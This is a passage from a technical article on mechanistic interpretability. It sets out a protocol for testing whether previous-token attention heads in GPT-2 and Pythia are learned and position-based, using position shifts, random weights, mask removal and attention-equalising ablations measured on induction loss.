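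A measurement can also match its random value in a head that has become specialised in training. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Hengyu Li, 2026) measured how strongly each head's combined query and key matrix rotates vectors. For random matrices the value is about 0.61. In the RoPE models, typical heads fell to between 0.40 and 0.45 during training, but the strongest previous-token heads stayed near 0.61. By this measure alone, the most specialised heads would look untrained. The tester should therefore compare the pattern itself, here the stripe, rather than a substitute for it.

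Rounding error in a random network is also a poor estimate of rounding error in a trained one. In Wang and colleagues' bf16 test of LLaMA-2-7B, shifting positions changed attention less with random weights than with trained ones, so a tolerance measured on a random network would be too strict for the trained model.

### A protocol for two previous-token heads

Head 11 in layer 4 of the smallest GPT-2 and head 2 in layer 5 of Pythia 410M (counting layers and heads from zero), both from Li's study, make a good worked example. Pythia applies RoPE to a quarter of the numbers in each query and key and leaves the rest without position information, so its scores also stay the same when all positions shift by the same amount.

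The test uses 100 ordinary passages of 256 tokens and 100 sequences in which 128 random tokens occur twice in the same order. The strength of the stripe is the average weight from each token after the first to the one before it, which would be 0.020 if all scores were equal. The tester also records the prediction loss and the largest total variation distance between matching rows. Every run uses 32-bit arithmetic at first, and the tester repeats any surprising result in float64.

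| Change | Expected in Pythia | Expected in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Strong stripe | Strong stripe |
| Batch of 32 instead of 1 | Same, apart from rounding | Same, apart from rounding |
| 64 masked padding tokens on the left, order positions | Same, apart from rounding | Same, apart from rounding |
| All position indices raised by 256 | Same, apart from rounding | Scores change; the stripe may weaken |
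| Indices of the second half raised by 64 | Stripe breaks at the boundary | Stripe probably breaks at the boundary |
| Random tokens instead of ordinary text | Stripe mostly stays | Stripe mostly stays |
| All weights random | About 0.02 | About 0.02 |
| Causal mask removed in the head's layer only | Previous token probably still ahead of the next | Next token may gain nearly as much weight |

The batch change sets the numerical floor, which is the difference to expect from floating-point error alone. Moving only the second half is the control that should fail. It puts the first token of that half 65 positions from its predecessor instead of 1, so a head that finds the previous token by distance must fail to find it.

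Random tokens test whether the stripe depends on content, much as the exchanges of Urrutia and colleagues do. A stripe can be independent of content. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes such a case, a purely positional previous-token head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head relies mostly on RoPE's fastest rotations, and the paper proves that these allow such stripes to be arbitrarily sharp.

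Of all the runs, the uniform shift has the least predictable result in GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues found large changes in the model's raw first-layer attention scores, but *positional kernels of attention heads* describes the positional patterns of several first-layer GPT-2 heads as roughly unchanged along the text. Both can be true because raw scores can change while the attention weights stay the same. Neither study measured the head in layer 4.

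GPT-2 could have learned a stripe that survives. Its trained position vectors lie roughly on a helix, where one step forward is much the same turn everywhere. In two dimensions, let pᵢ = (cos ωi, sin ωi), and let W be a rotation by the angle ω. The position part of the score is then

pᵢᵀWpⱼ = cos(ω(i − j − 1))

The head's attention score is highest at j = i − 1 for every position i, so the head finds the previous token wherever the text begins. GPT-2's architecture allows this but does not guarantee it, so if the stripe at j = i − 1 survives a shift in position, the result is evidence about what training produced. In Pythia, the same result confirms only that the software applies RoPE correctly, because RoPE encodes relative position by design.

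Removing the mask tests where the direction of the stripe comes from. Li suggests that GPT-2's strongest previous-token heads match neighbouring position vectors in a largely symmetric way. If the combined matrix M is fully symmetric, and leaving out the trained biases,

s(i, i + 1) = xᵢᵀMxᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ₊₁ᵀMxᵢ = s(i + 1, i)

A token's score for the next token then equals the next token's score for it. In a previous-token head that score is high, so removing the mask should produce a second stripe above the diagonal. Training would have taught the head to find neighbours on either side, and the mask would have left only the earlier one. A rotation can make the scores differ between the two directions. For example, if the rotation is one radian per token and the key is aligned to the previous position, the previous token scores 1 and the next token scores cos 2, or about −0.42.

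The verdicts in the next table hold only if the padding run agrees with the original and the half-shifted control differs from it. If the control matched the original to the last digit, that would mean the new indices never reached the model.

| Stripe after the uniform shift | Stripe with random weights | Loss after the shift | Verdict for Pythia | Verdict for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Absent | Normal | Learned, on the evidence of the random weights alone | Learned, and based on distance |
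| Stays | Present | Normal | No evidence of learning | No evidence of learning |
| Breaks | Absent | Normal | Rounding or a software fault in the shifted run | Learned, and tied to absolute position |
| Breaks | Absent | Higher | Rounding or a software fault in the shifted run | Learned, but absolute position and unfamiliar input are both possible causes |

Running the Pythia test in float64 shows whether a discrepancy comes from rounding or from a fault. The last row for GPT-2 is ambiguous, and interpreting it requires the run that forces the original weights back into the head.

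### Whether the stripe affects the output

A stripe can pass every run in the protocol and still have no effect on the model's predictions. This can happen because the value vectors it collects are close to zero or because no later layer uses the result.

To test this, the tester replaces the head's attention weights with equal weights on all permitted keys, leaves everything else in the model unchanged and measures the loss. The loss is best measured on the second half of the repeated random sequences, because the model can predict the next token there only from the earlier copy. Induction heads make this prediction using tags from previous-token heads.

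Li's measurements suggest that the previous-token heads in GPT-2 and Pythia both matter for induction. Of all earlier heads, GPT-2's previous-token head had the output that best matched what each of three induction heads reads, and Pythia's did the same for three others. When Li removed the asymmetric part of the GPT-2 head's matrix, the loss on an induction task rose by about half. On ordinary text, the same operation raised the loss by at most 0.02 for any head, so an average over ordinary text could easily hide the effect. In three RoPE models, removing the part of a previous-token head's score that distinguishes forward from backward eliminated induction. These operations changed only part of each head's scores, so they test the stripe less directly than setting the attention weights equal would.

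If the loss does not rise, the stripe may still be in use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that other parts of a network can compensate for a disabled one. Similarly, small models in Li's training experiments learned another way to build these heads when one way was blocked, although banning asymmetric matrices slowed models with learned absolute positions by a factor of 2.9. The tester should therefore also equalise the weights of all the strong previous-token heads at once. If the loss on repeated sequences rises only then, the heads had been compensating for one another.
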